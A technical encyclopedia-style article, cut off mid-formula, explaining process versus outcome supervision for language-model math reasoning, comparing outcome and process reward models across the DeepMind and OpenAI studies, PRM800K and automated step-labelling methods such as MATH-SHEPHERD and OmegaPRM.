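# Process supervision and self-checking in language models

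## Background: reasoning steps, reward models and two kinds of feedback

Process supervision trains AI systems by giving feedback on each step of their reasoning. Outcome supervision, which is cheaper and more common, gives feedback only on whether the final answer is right. Both terms are used mostly in research on large language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers first compared the two on school mathematics, where answers are easy for a computer to check but the reasoning behind them is hard to check. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes process supervision as "rewarding each correct step of reasoning".

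Language models now also check their own work, often testing a result and going back to an earlier line before they answer. A popular explanation is that models check their steps because process supervision rewarded those steps in training. Whether that is true depends on which model received the feedback and what the feedback could have taught it.

### Chains of thought

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a language model writes before its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a few worked examples in the prompt are enough to make a large model produce one. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The standard prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the new prompt also gave the working. The next question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses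 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the standard prompt, but after the new prompt it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that describes the technique as now standard, it raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems.

The gain seems to come from the reasoning itself. When Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead of the working, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same as without a chain of thought. The same happened when the model wrote the reasoning after the answer. A model produces each token based on all the text before it, so it can build on earlier correct steps, but a single mistake can also carry forward and ruin a long solution.

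A step is one unit of the chain that someone can grade separately. In the early studies, each line was a step. Step labels apply to what the model wrote, and *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) cautioned that the written steps need not match the computation inside the network.

### Reward models and their uses

A reward model takes a problem and a solution and returns a score. It is usually a language model itself, with its output reduced to a number $r$ between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the solution is correct. To train it, researchers collect many solutions, attach a label $y$ to each (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and adjust the model to minimise a loss, typically

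$$-\,y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r).$$

The loss is near zero when score and label agree, and it grows without bound as the score approaches the wrong end of the scale. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same loss for models that score single steps. A verifier is any model or program that judges a solution or a step, and the generator is the model that writes the solutions.

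Work on trained verifiers for school mathematics starts with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the OpenAI paper that also introduced GSM8K. The team argued that language models had "no mechanism to correct their own errors", so solutions that went off course rarely recovered. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 as the generator, sampled 100 solutions to every training problem, labelled each one by its final answer alone and trained another model to predict the label. On a test problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With 6 billion parameters each, the generator and verifier together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters that answered once. Some results suggested that the verifier's checking was fairly shallow. Accuracy rose with the number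 of samples up to about 400 per problem and then fell, which the team attributed to wrong solutions that happened to score well. A small verifier also did well with a large generator, and the team suspected that it relied more on coarse heuristics than on thorough checking.

Best-of-N sampling generates N solutions and keeps the one the verifier scores highest. This improves the answers without changing the generator.

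Any verifier has to beat majority voting, which needs no verifier. The generator writes many solutions to a problem, and the most frequent final answer wins. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested this on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. With 40 samples per problem and no extra training, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Voting can work even when most samples are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are scattered over many values, the right one still gets the most votes. If they cluster on one value, more samples make that wrong answer more likely to win. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and it ignores the steps that led to them.

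Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the generator. The generator writes a solution, the solution earns a reward, and training adjusts the generator's parameters so that text with a high reward becomes more probable. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the simplest form of the update:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx (R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

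$R$ is the reward for the solution and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of several attempts at the same problem $x$. Each term in the sum is the change to the parameters $\theta$ that would make one token $y_t$ more probable. Every term is multiplied by the same number, $R-b$, so tokens in useful and useless lines get the same weight.

The reward can come from a reward model, but none is needed when a program can check the result, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or running tests on code. Outcome-reward RL is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from such an automatic check. It is often called RLVR in papers, for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

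### One equation, three solutions

Suppose a generator has produced three attempts at solving the equation 3(x + 2) = x + 14, whose solution is x = 4. A cross marks each line that does not follow from the one before it.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 3x + 6 = x + 14 | 3x + 6 = x + 14 | 3x + 2 = x + 14 ✗ |
| Step 2 | 3x = x + 8 | 3x = x + 8 | 3x = x + 12 |
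| Step 3 | 2x = 8 | 4x = 8 ✗ | 3x = 12 ✗ |
| Step 4 | x = 4 | x = 2 | x = 4 |
| Outcome label | correct | incorrect | correct |
| Process labels | all four steps correct | steps 1 and 2 correct, first error at step 3 | first error at step 1 |

Solution A is correct at every step. Solution B adds x at step 3 where it should subtract it. Solution C doesn't multiply the 2 by 3, which leaves the right-hand side 4 too large at step 2, and then drops the x from that side. Since x happens to be 4, these two errors cancel.

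For solution A, the two kinds of feedback carry the same information. For B, the outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while the process labels locate it. For C, they conflict. Researchers differ in how they treat the steps after an error. Uesato and colleagues marked every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect, so B's last line counts as wrong even though its division is valid. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, stopped labelling at the mistake.

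An outcome reward model (ORM) is a verifier trained on labels that record only whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step. Best-of-N needs a single number per solution, and one way to get it from a PRM is to multiply the step scores. If B's steps scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.60, the solution would score about 0.06, far below what a sound solution should get. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) points out that the two names describe types of reward model, and that training a PRM does not necessarily require step-level data.

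Outcome labels don't show which steps caused a success or a failure. Working this out is called the credit assignment problem. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, posed it in 1961, in a passage that *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) quotes: "how can we assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions?" Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA, another Google model, and found that 46% were correct except for a minor mistake, such as a calculator error or a missing step. An outcome label marks the correct steps in those solutions as part of a failure.

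The three attempts at the equation show how this can affect reinforcement learning. An automatic check of the answers gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0 and 1. A common recipe, which Bista also works through, subtracts the group's mean reward (0.67) and divides by the standard deviation (0.47). Every token of A and C then gets a weight of about +0.7, and every token of B gets about −1.4. A and B open with the same two correct lines, so those lines get a net weight of about −0.7, while C's faulty opening gets +0.7. Training on this batch would make the correct first line less probable and the wrong one more probable.

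Such accidents tend to average out over thousands of samples, because in mathematics wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. But the averaging is slow, especially for long solutions. *InT* (2026) warns that when a solution runs to hundreds of steps, the noise can overwhelm the learning signal. Rewarding only the final answer is crude, but it remains normal practice. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), from Meta, describes current methods as spreading a single outcome reward evenly over all tokens. Process labels avoid much of the difficulty by marking the faulty step directly, but somebody or something has to supply them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still names getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge.

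Solution C also contains trace errors, which are wrong reasoning steps in a solution whose final answer is right. Real trace errors can look much like those in C. In one problem that Uesato and colleagues used, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week. He sells 20, 15, 12 and 18, a total of 65, which leaves him 55 short. One of their models, trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone, added the sales up to 55 and subtracted that from 120 to get 65. It then treated the 65 as the number of crates sold and subtracted it from 120 to get 55. This solution passes an answer check, and also a majority vote if enough samples agree on 55. The frequency of trace errors varies with the model and the problems. Among 50 right answers from LaMDA, Wei and colleagues found two that the model had reached by coincidence.

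### Grading from outside and checking from within

Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and the verifier separate, mainly to stop the generator from overfitting, although they noted that the two could in principle be combined. In a system like theirs, the verifier scores a solution after it is complete. The score can be used to choose which solution a user sees or as a reward in later training, but it cannot guide the generator while it is writing that solution.

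Self-checking happens inside the generator's own output. Suppose the model kept writing after reaching x = 2 in solution B. It might substitute 2 into the equation, get 12 on the left and 16 on the right, and write that the answer must be wrong. This is self-verification, a model's judgement of whether its own step or answer is correct. Returning to step 2 is backtracking, and replacing the faulty line with 2x = 8 is self-correction. Substituting 4 into the equation would not reveal any error in solution C's steps, because 4 satisfies the equation. A model that checks its answers well may therefore still be poor at checking its steps.

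The two kinds of feedback are not always clearly separate. Zheng and colleagues describe systems in which one model both writes reasoning and grades it, and the grades are used in training. Still, grading reasoning afterwards serves a different purpose from checking it in time to change the next line, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues could assume that models did not repair their own mistakes. That was no longer true by late 2024, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1. Research on step-level graders had grown in the meantime, but it could explain the change only if step scores reached the generator during training, since best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged. The scores would also have to have favoured checking, and the early labelling rules make this doubtful. Suppose a version of solution B goes wrong at step 3, backtracks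 and ends at x = 4. The rule of Uesato and colleagues labels every step from the error onward "incorrect", including the repair, while a check of only the final answer gives the solution full marks.

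## 2022–2023: Do step labels beat answer labels?

Answer labels are easy to produce when a program can compare a final answer with the correct one. Step labels take far more work, because someone who understands the problem has to read the solution line by line. Two early research teams tested whether this extra work improves results, and their findings seem to conflict. In November 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found that both kinds of feedback led to about the same number of right answers. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that step labels produced a clearly better verifier.

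### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues worked on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter model and measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of the 1,319 test problems that a system gets wrong. Trace error is the share of its correctly answered solutions that contain at least one wrong step. No program could detect wrong steps reliably, so human raters read 200 correctly answered solutions from each system.

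The team used "process-based" to cover both step labels and fine-tuning the model to imitate GSM8K's worked solutions, since a worked solution demonstrates every step. The outcome-based alternative started from a prompt with five worked examples and then applied outcome-reward RL. In each of five rounds, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the team fine-tuned it on those with the right final answer. Imitation needed hundreds of tokens of human-written text per problem, while the outcome-based method needed only the answer, which is one to four tokens.

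The reward models also differed greatly in how much data they were trained on. The ORM was trained on 96 sampled solutions to each of the 7,118 training problems, or roughly 680,000 solutions. For the PRM, annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, which gave 9,856 step labels. A major mistake was a false statement, or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Annotators could see GSM8K's reference solution. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a qualifying test, and the team later discarded the work of four who disagreed too often with the others.

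Because it had so few step labels, the team started from the finished ORM and adjusted it rather than training the PRM from scratch. The PRM was therefore trained on both kinds of label, so the comparison measures how much roughly 10,000 step labels add to a verifier already trained on answer labels.

At test time the generator produced 96 solutions per problem. Without a reward model, the system chose the most common final answer. With a reward model, it added up the scores of all solutions that shared a final answer, chose the answer with the highest total and returned the best-scoring solution for it. The table gives the main results in percent. For trace error, the low end of each range counts only solutions that both raters marked as faulty, and the high end counts those that at least one rater marked as faulty.

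| Generator | How the system chose | Trace error | Range | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 | 23.5 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 | 22.3 |
| RL on final answers | ORM | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 | 16.6 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | ORM | 4.4 | 0.6–8.3 | 14.8 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | PRM | 3.5 | 0.5–6.5 | 14.1 |

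Imitation and final-answer RL had similar final-answer error rates with voting (22.3% and 23.5%), but RL left far more faulty reasoning behind the right answers. In one example, which the team chose because it was bad, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The problem is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly computed six masks a day, but then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that a day has two days in it. It multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the right answer, 12.

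The ranges are wide because the raters often disagreed. When annotators looked for the first mistake in the training solutions, they agreed 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. Kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. When raters judged whether a right-answer solution was sound throughout, kappa was only 0.34. A solution with a wrong answer usually has one clear-cut error, while a fault that doesn't affect the answer can be a matter of taste. The team printed five randomly chosen "trace errors" and considered one perfectly correct, where the rater had objected to a blank line. The exact percentages therefore mean little, but the order is more trustworthy, since RL on final answers did worse than imitation at both ends of the range, with and without the ORM.

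The last two rows of the table compare step labels with answer labels directly, and the difference almost disappears. The PRM's advantage is about nine of 1,319 test problems in final-answer error and about two of 200 solutions in trace error. On pre-algebra problems from a different dataset, the ORM did slightly better, with 65.4% error against the PRM's 67.7%.

One reason is that the ORM had learned something close to grading steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its score after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on.

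Solutions A and B from the equation example help to explain this. They open with the same two correct lines, but an ORM's training data labels those lines "correct" in A and "incorrect" in B. A verifier trained on many such openings can't predict how each solution will end, so the best it can do is score the lines by how often they lead to the right answer, which favours sound lines. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ORM's scores also matched the step labels more closely than the answer labels after the last line of a solution. At that point the two labels differ only for solutions with trace errors, so the ORM seems to have learned to detect some of these errors even though its training data marked them as correct. The team suspected that a model can recognise a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer itself, but warned that this could be specific to mathematics,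 where bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer.

An ORM could thus replace much of the expensive feedback. When the team used the ORM's scores as the reward in RL, in place of a check of the final answer, trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. (It also trained a generator on the PRM's step scores, with about the same results as with the ORM.)

At first the annotators also wrote a corrected version of each faulty step. The team stopped this because some corrections put the result before the calculation, which a model that writes from left to right can't easily imitate. Others pulled the solution back towards the reference solution even when the model had taken a different valid route. The finished dataset marks where a solution fails but contains no corrections.

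### How OpenAI collected 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems that require more than grade-school arithmetic. All large models in the study started from the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token, and were trained further on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. The team then briefly fine-tuned the generator on its own solutions that reached the right answer. This was meant to teach it to write one step per line, not to give it new skills.

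Human labellers marked every step as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and makes progress. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, but gets no closer to the solution. Any other step is negative. Labellers could also use "neutral" for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea, so that the team could decide later how to count them. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, to avoid biasing them towards one method.

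One labelled solution in the dataset, PRM800K, tries to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model first wrote that it was looking for the largest integer that divides both numbers, and then that it could factor them into primes. The labeller rated both lines neutral. In the third line the model wrote 200,000 = 2⁵ · 10⁴ = 2⁹ · 5⁴, but 2⁵ · 10⁴ is 320,000. The labeller rated this line negative and grading ended there, although the solution continued to a final answer of 320,000. The correct answer is 40,000.

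Stopping at the first error kept the comparison with outcome labels simple, because step labels then add only the location of the first mistake. It also limited the labeling work, since a person who has no final answer to check against must find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong.

In the first phase of the project, which supplied about 5% of the data, labellers compared several possible next steps and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made no progress. In the second phase, labellers graded complete solutions. The team generated many solutions to each problem, scored them with its best PRM so far, and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers.

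The team called these "convincing wrong-answer solutions". If a solution scores high but reaches a wrong answer, the PRM must have accepted at least one bad step, so a human label on that solution will correct a mistake. Labeling a solution with an obvious blunder would improve the PRM little. Selecting solutions this way is a form of active learning, in which the current model helps choose the examples that people label next. The second phase ran for ten rounds, and the team retrained the PRM after each one.

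Before the second phase, every labeller took a 30-question test and had to agree with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. Each round then included 10 to 20 more test questions, and the team removed labellers who had become careless. The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Excluding test questions and unfinished work left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Because of how the team selected solutions, only 14% of them end correctly, though 73% of the individual steps are correct.

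To have enough problems, the team moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500. Later researchers adopted those 500 as a benchmark called MATH500.

### From step scores to a solution score

The PRM reads a solution and, after the last token of each step, predicts the label that a human would give. Training maximises the probability of the actual labels:

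$$\max_\phi \sum_i \log p_\phi(\ell_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_i),$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_i$ the i-th step, $\ell_i$ its label and $\phi$ the PRM's parameters. Each label is a single token, so an ordinary language model can do this without changes to its design, and one pass over a solution yields all the step scores. In the version that worked best, the score $r_i$ is the probability that the step is either positive or neutral.

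Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by the product $r_1 r_2 \cdots r_n$, which they read as the probability that every step is correct. This reading makes sense because labelling stopped at the first error, so the PRM was trained only on steps that follow a correct beginning. Each $r_i$ therefore estimates the probability that step $i$ is correct given that all earlier steps are, and the product estimates the probability that all the steps are correct.

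An alternative is to take the lowest step score, on the grounds that a chain is as strong as its weakest link. The two rules can prefer different solutions:

| | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long solution | ten steps at 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Short solution | three steps at 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

The product rule ranks the short solution higher, although each of its steps is more doubtful. The long solution has ten steps, each with a 3% chance of being wrong, so it has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. The minimum rule ranks the long solution higher because the number of steps doesn't matter. If the long solution had only eight steps, its product would be 0.784, compared with 0.779 for the short one, and it would rank higher under both rules.

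The team acknowledged that the product slightly disadvantages solutions with more steps, but this hardly mattered in its tests. The system solved 78.2% of the problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. When neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%, so the best and worst of the four results differed by four problems out of 500.

Adding a check that merely confirms the result can't raise a solution's score under either the product rule or the minimum rule. The PRM reads from left to right, so a later line can't raise the scores of earlier ones. Suppose solution A ends with an extra line that substitutes x = 4 into the equation and confirms that both sides equal 18. Even if the PRM gives that line 0.98, the product falls by 2%. Under the minimum rule, the extra line leaves the score unchanged at best.

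### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

For each of the 500 test problems, the generator wrote 1,860 solutions, and each method chose one. The PRM's choice had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM did best at every number of candidates tested, and its lead grew as that number increased. Combining its scores with voting brought no noticeable gain.

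On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly with more candidates, much as Cobbe and colleagues had seen with their verifier in 2021, but the PRM's did not. The PRM could also find rare correct solutions. In one example, it ranked a valid solution first for a trigonometry problem that the generator solved in only 0.1% of its attempts, or about twice in 1,860.

The 78.2% result on MATH is long out of date. In *R-PRM* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 73.0% with a single attempt and 79.6% with a majority vote over eight. A PRM of similar size, trained on PRM800K, reached 80.0% by choosing among the same eight solutions. The strongest PRM in that comparison reached 82.2%, although at least one of the eight solutions was right for 88.8% of the problems. The large advantage over voting that OpenAI found in 2023 does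 not necessarily hold for other generators and smaller N.

### Same solutions, different labels

The large-scale comparison was confounded in two ways. First, the models trained on different data. The PRM used PRM800K, which consists mostly of wrong solutions that the team had picked for their difficulty. The ORM used 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set more than ten times as large that had no overlap with PRM800K. Training the ORM on PRM800K alone would also have been unfair, because nearly all the answer labels would have been "incorrect". Second, a final-answer check counts solutions such as C as correct, so the ORM might have lost because some of its labels were wrong, rather than because they were less detailed.

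Separating these explanations would have taken several large sets of human labels, which cost too much. Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on its judgements. The small models had received about 200 times less computation in pre-training than GPT-4. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and three kinds of reward model learned from exactly the same solutions:

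| Labels | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | correct | incorrect | correct |
| Large PRM, one label per solution | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
| Large PRM, one label per step | all steps correct | error at step 3 | error at step 1 |

The entries show what each method would give for the three solutions of the equation if the large PRM detected every error. A step counted as wrong when the PRM gave the "negative" label a probability above 20%, a threshold the team chose because the PRM was slightly too lenient.

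When the reward models chose among 500 solutions, step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, followed by single labels from the large PRM and then final-answer checks. The gap between the two kinds of single label shows how much harm solutions like C do. The large PRM's step labels and single labels differ only in whether they locate the error, so the gap between them shows how much knowing the location helps. Lightman and colleagues considered this second gap the fairer comparison because they thought MATH has unusually many right answers with wrong reasoning, but they left the choice to the reader.

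This is the strongest evidence in the paper that step labels themselves help. But the labels came from a model already trained on hundreds of thousands of human step labels, so the experiment shows how much information good step labels carry. It leaves open whether human labels are worth their price.

The team explained the result by credit assignment. They reasoned that most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so one more "incorrect" label adds little information.

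The team used the same small-scale setup to test active learning. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 solutions to each problem. They then selected a training set in which 80% were the most convincing solutions with wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. The large PRM labelled the selected solutions. Judging by the slopes of the fitted trend lines, random sampling would need about 2.6 times as many labels to achieve the same performance.

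The estimate is rough. The largest actively selected dataset did slightly worse than the trend predicted, perhaps because it included a fifth of the available solutions, which left little room for selection. The team also tried retraining the selecting model as new labels came in, as it had done while building PRM800K, but in the small-scale test this was unstable and gave no improvement. The evidence therefore supports choosing convincing wrong answers but not repeatedly retraining the model that selects them.

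### New exams and missed mistakes

Competition problems circulate on the internet, and some of the MATH test problems had probably been in GPT-4's training data. Lightman and colleagues therefore also used exams released after that data was collected. The exams were from Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which American high-school students can take for college credit, and from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). For each question, the methods chose among 100 solutions. The paper's text gives the number of questions as 224, but the counts for the individual exams add up to 234.

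| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM scored highest on all four tests of unfamiliar material, including physics and chemistry, although its step labels covered only mathematics. The individual results depend on few questions, since the PRM beat voting by two questions in AP Physics and beat the ORM by between three and four on the AMC. The ORM did worse than simple voting, which uses no verifier, on all three AP exams, and beat it overall only because of the AMC.

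The paper also shows four wrong solutions that the PRM accepted:

- In a counting problem, the generator claimed there were five ways to exchange a ball of the same colour because there were five colours. It overlooked that one player had two balls to choose from, so the count was too low by a factor of two.
- In an equation, it collected the linear terms on the left-hand side but forgot to change the right-hand side.
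- In a long division, it left out the zeros at the start of the repeating decimals.
- In a problem about a sequence, it claimed that the terms repeat every 12 places. They repeat every 10.

All four lines look like ordinary steps in a sound solution. A reader has to redo the count or the calculation to catch the error. The PRM outputs its verdict as a single token without writing out any work, which may be why it misses such errors. According to the paper, it occasionally missed counting mistakes of this sort.

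Later tests measured this weakness in smaller models. *GenPRM* (2025) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K, which had to find the first error in a solution or confirm that there was none. On MATH problems, it accepted 90.1% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 48.0% of the faulty ones. On olympiad problems, it located the error in 35.7% of the faulty solutions. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also found that a PRM trained on PRM800K tended to accept incorrect steps as correct. A PRM that misses errors can still be useful for best-of-N, where it only has to rank a good solution above the bad ones, but it is much less reliable for judging a single solution.

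### Why the two teams got different results

Lightman and colleagues attributed the disagreement to the amount of step supervision. In their small-scale experiment, a PRM trained on few labelled solutions did about as well as an ORM trained on many, and the PRM did better when it also had many. DeepMind had made a similar comparison, with step labels for 1,560 solutions and answer labels for roughly 680,000. PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels as DeepMind's set. DeepMind's PRM had also started as a copy of the ORM, so it is unsurprising that a small amount of extra training changed little.

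The explanation fits the numbers, but the two studies also used different problems, which could matter as much. *MATH-SHEPHERD* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides a useful test because it compares ORMs and PRMs trained on the same solutions, for both GSM8K and MATH. Its step labels came from a program instead of people. Each verifier chose among 256 solutions, and the table gives the percentage of problems solved.

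| Generator | GSM8K, ORM | GSM8K, PRM | MATH500, ORM | MATH500, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 91.8 | 93.2 | 40.4 | 44.5 |
| LLemma-34B | 90.0 | 90.9 | 43.7 | 46.0 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 92.6 | 93.3 | 45.3 | 47.0 |

The PRM's lead on GSM8K was only 0.7 to 1.4 points, even with about 170,000 labelled solutions, more than a hundred times as many as Uesato and colleagues had. On MATH500 it was 1.7 to 4.1 points. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to GSM8K being easier, with fewer steps per solution, which makes it easier for an ORM to learn which steps matter. The human datasets also suggest that GSM8K solutions are shorter. DeepMind's annotators produced about 6 labels per GSM8K solution, while OpenAI's annotators produced nearly 11 per MATH solution, even though they usually stopped at the first error.

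But a verifier that already gets more than 90% right has little room to improve. Measured as a share of the ORM's remaining errors, the PRM removed 9–17% on GSM8K and only 3–7% on MATH500, so its advantage is now larger on GSM8K. DeepMind's PRM had removed about 5% on GSM8K. By this measure, more step labels did help on easy problems, as OpenAI's explanation predicts. This measure is also flawed, because no verifier can solve a problem for which all 256 candidates are wrong, and MATH500 must have many more of those. OpenAI's own results also count against difficulty as the main cause, since the PRM beat the ORM on the easiest fifth of MATH problems as well as on the hardest. I can't confidently name a single cause, but the number of labels probably explains a good part of the disagreement, and the length of the solutions is probably a second factor.

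Answer labels were also somewhat useful even when step labels were plentiful. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers on the easier problems in PRM800K and found that a verifier trained on both kinds of label was better at choosing solutions than a pure PRM or a pure ORM. When they repeated this with the MATH-SHEPHERD labels, adding answer labels made no significant difference.

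The evidence overall still favoured step labels for choosing solutions in 2025, when the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* concluded that PRMs generally outperform ORMs at this. The survey also describes theoretical work in which outcome labels can be as statistically efficient as step labels, given sufficient coverage. Coverage means, roughly, that the sampled solutions include enough of the situations a solver can get into. If thousands of solutions share an opening and then diverge, comparing their final answers eventually shows which continuation was bad. On a hard problem that the generator almost never solves, there are too few successes to compare, so having a person point out the faulty line saves a lot of sampling.

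### What the generator learned

Lightman and colleagues trained only reward models. "We do not attempt to improve the generator with reinforcement learning", they wrote, though they called such training a natural next step. The 78.2% score therefore came from two models used together. The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. The 800,000 labels would not have helped a user who asked the generator for a single solution.

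OpenAI blurred this distinction when it announced that it had "trained a model" to solve mathematical problems by rewarding each correct step, which sounds as if the model that wrote the solutions was trained on those rewards. Both papers argue that rewarding the process is safer than rewarding outcomes, but the OpenAI experiments could not test how such rewards affect a generator, because no generator received them.

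The team also did not study self-checking. It did not measure how often the generator tested a result, went back or revised a line, and the PRM could not have changed this behavior because the generator was fixed. The labels would also have been poorly suited to teaching self-checking, because grading in the second phase stopped at the first negative step, leaving any later recovery unlabeled.

One of the published solutions contains something close to a check. The generator solved this problem in only 5.8% of its attempts, and in steps 7 and 8 of the published solution it began to guess values and test them. The researchers note that models often go wrong at this point by claiming that a guess works when it doesn't. Here the guess did work, and the PRM accepted each step. The generator had not been trained on step scores. Apart from next-token prediction, its only training was a brief fine-tuning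 on format, for which the team had selected solutions by their final answers.

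## 2023–2026: Replacing the human graders

PRM800K needed labellers who could follow competition mathematics, and it covers only solutions from models built on GPT-4. In December 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues published MATH-SHEPHERD, a way to label steps without human graders, which several later teams refined. Automatic labels are much cheaper, but they usually record how often a model reaches the right answer from a step, whereas human labels record whether the step is correct.

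### Labels from sampled completions

Peiyi Wang and colleagues defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. To label a step, they gave a second model, the completer, the problem and the solution up to that point, and had it finish the solution N times. A program compared each final answer with the known one. The result is a Monte Carlo estimate, which means an estimate from random samples:

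$$c_i=\frac{\text{completions from step } i \text{ that reach the right answer}}{N}.$$

The share $c_i$ can serve as a "soft" label between 0 and 1. A "hard" label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 otherwise. The team trained its PRM on hard labels, mainly because an ordinary language model can predict them as single tokens.

The main dataset used eight completions per step from LLemma-7B, an open language model for mathematics. It covers about 270,000 solutions to MATH problems and 170,000 to GSM8K problems. A ten-step solution takes 80 completions. The team named this computation as a limitation, although it still cost far less than human annotation.

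To test the labels, the team graded 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four completions per step from LLaMA2-70B, the hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. Older automatic methods, which compared each step with reference solutions, reached 61% to 76%. The main dataset used a much smaller completer and also covers harder problems, so the 86% doesn't carry over to it directly. Labels also got clearly worse when the completer had not been trained on the questions.

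### Searching for the first error

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used a binary search to reduce the number of completions needed to find an error. Their method, OmegaPRM, takes a solution with a wrong final answer and runs completions from its midpoint. If any completion succeeds, the method treats the first half as sound and looks for the error in the second half. If all of them fail, it looks in the first half. It repeats this until one step is left. In the paper's example, a quarter of the completions succeed after step 4, half after step 6 and none after step 7, so three checks are enough to identify step 7 as the error. With eight completions per check, a solution cut into 16 pieces needs 32 completions over four rounds of halving, compared with 128 if every piece is checked.

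OmegaPRM also keeps all the completions in a tree and searches the failed ones for errors in turn. Each failed completion gets a priority score,

$$Q=\alpha^{1-c}\,\beta^{\ell/L},$$

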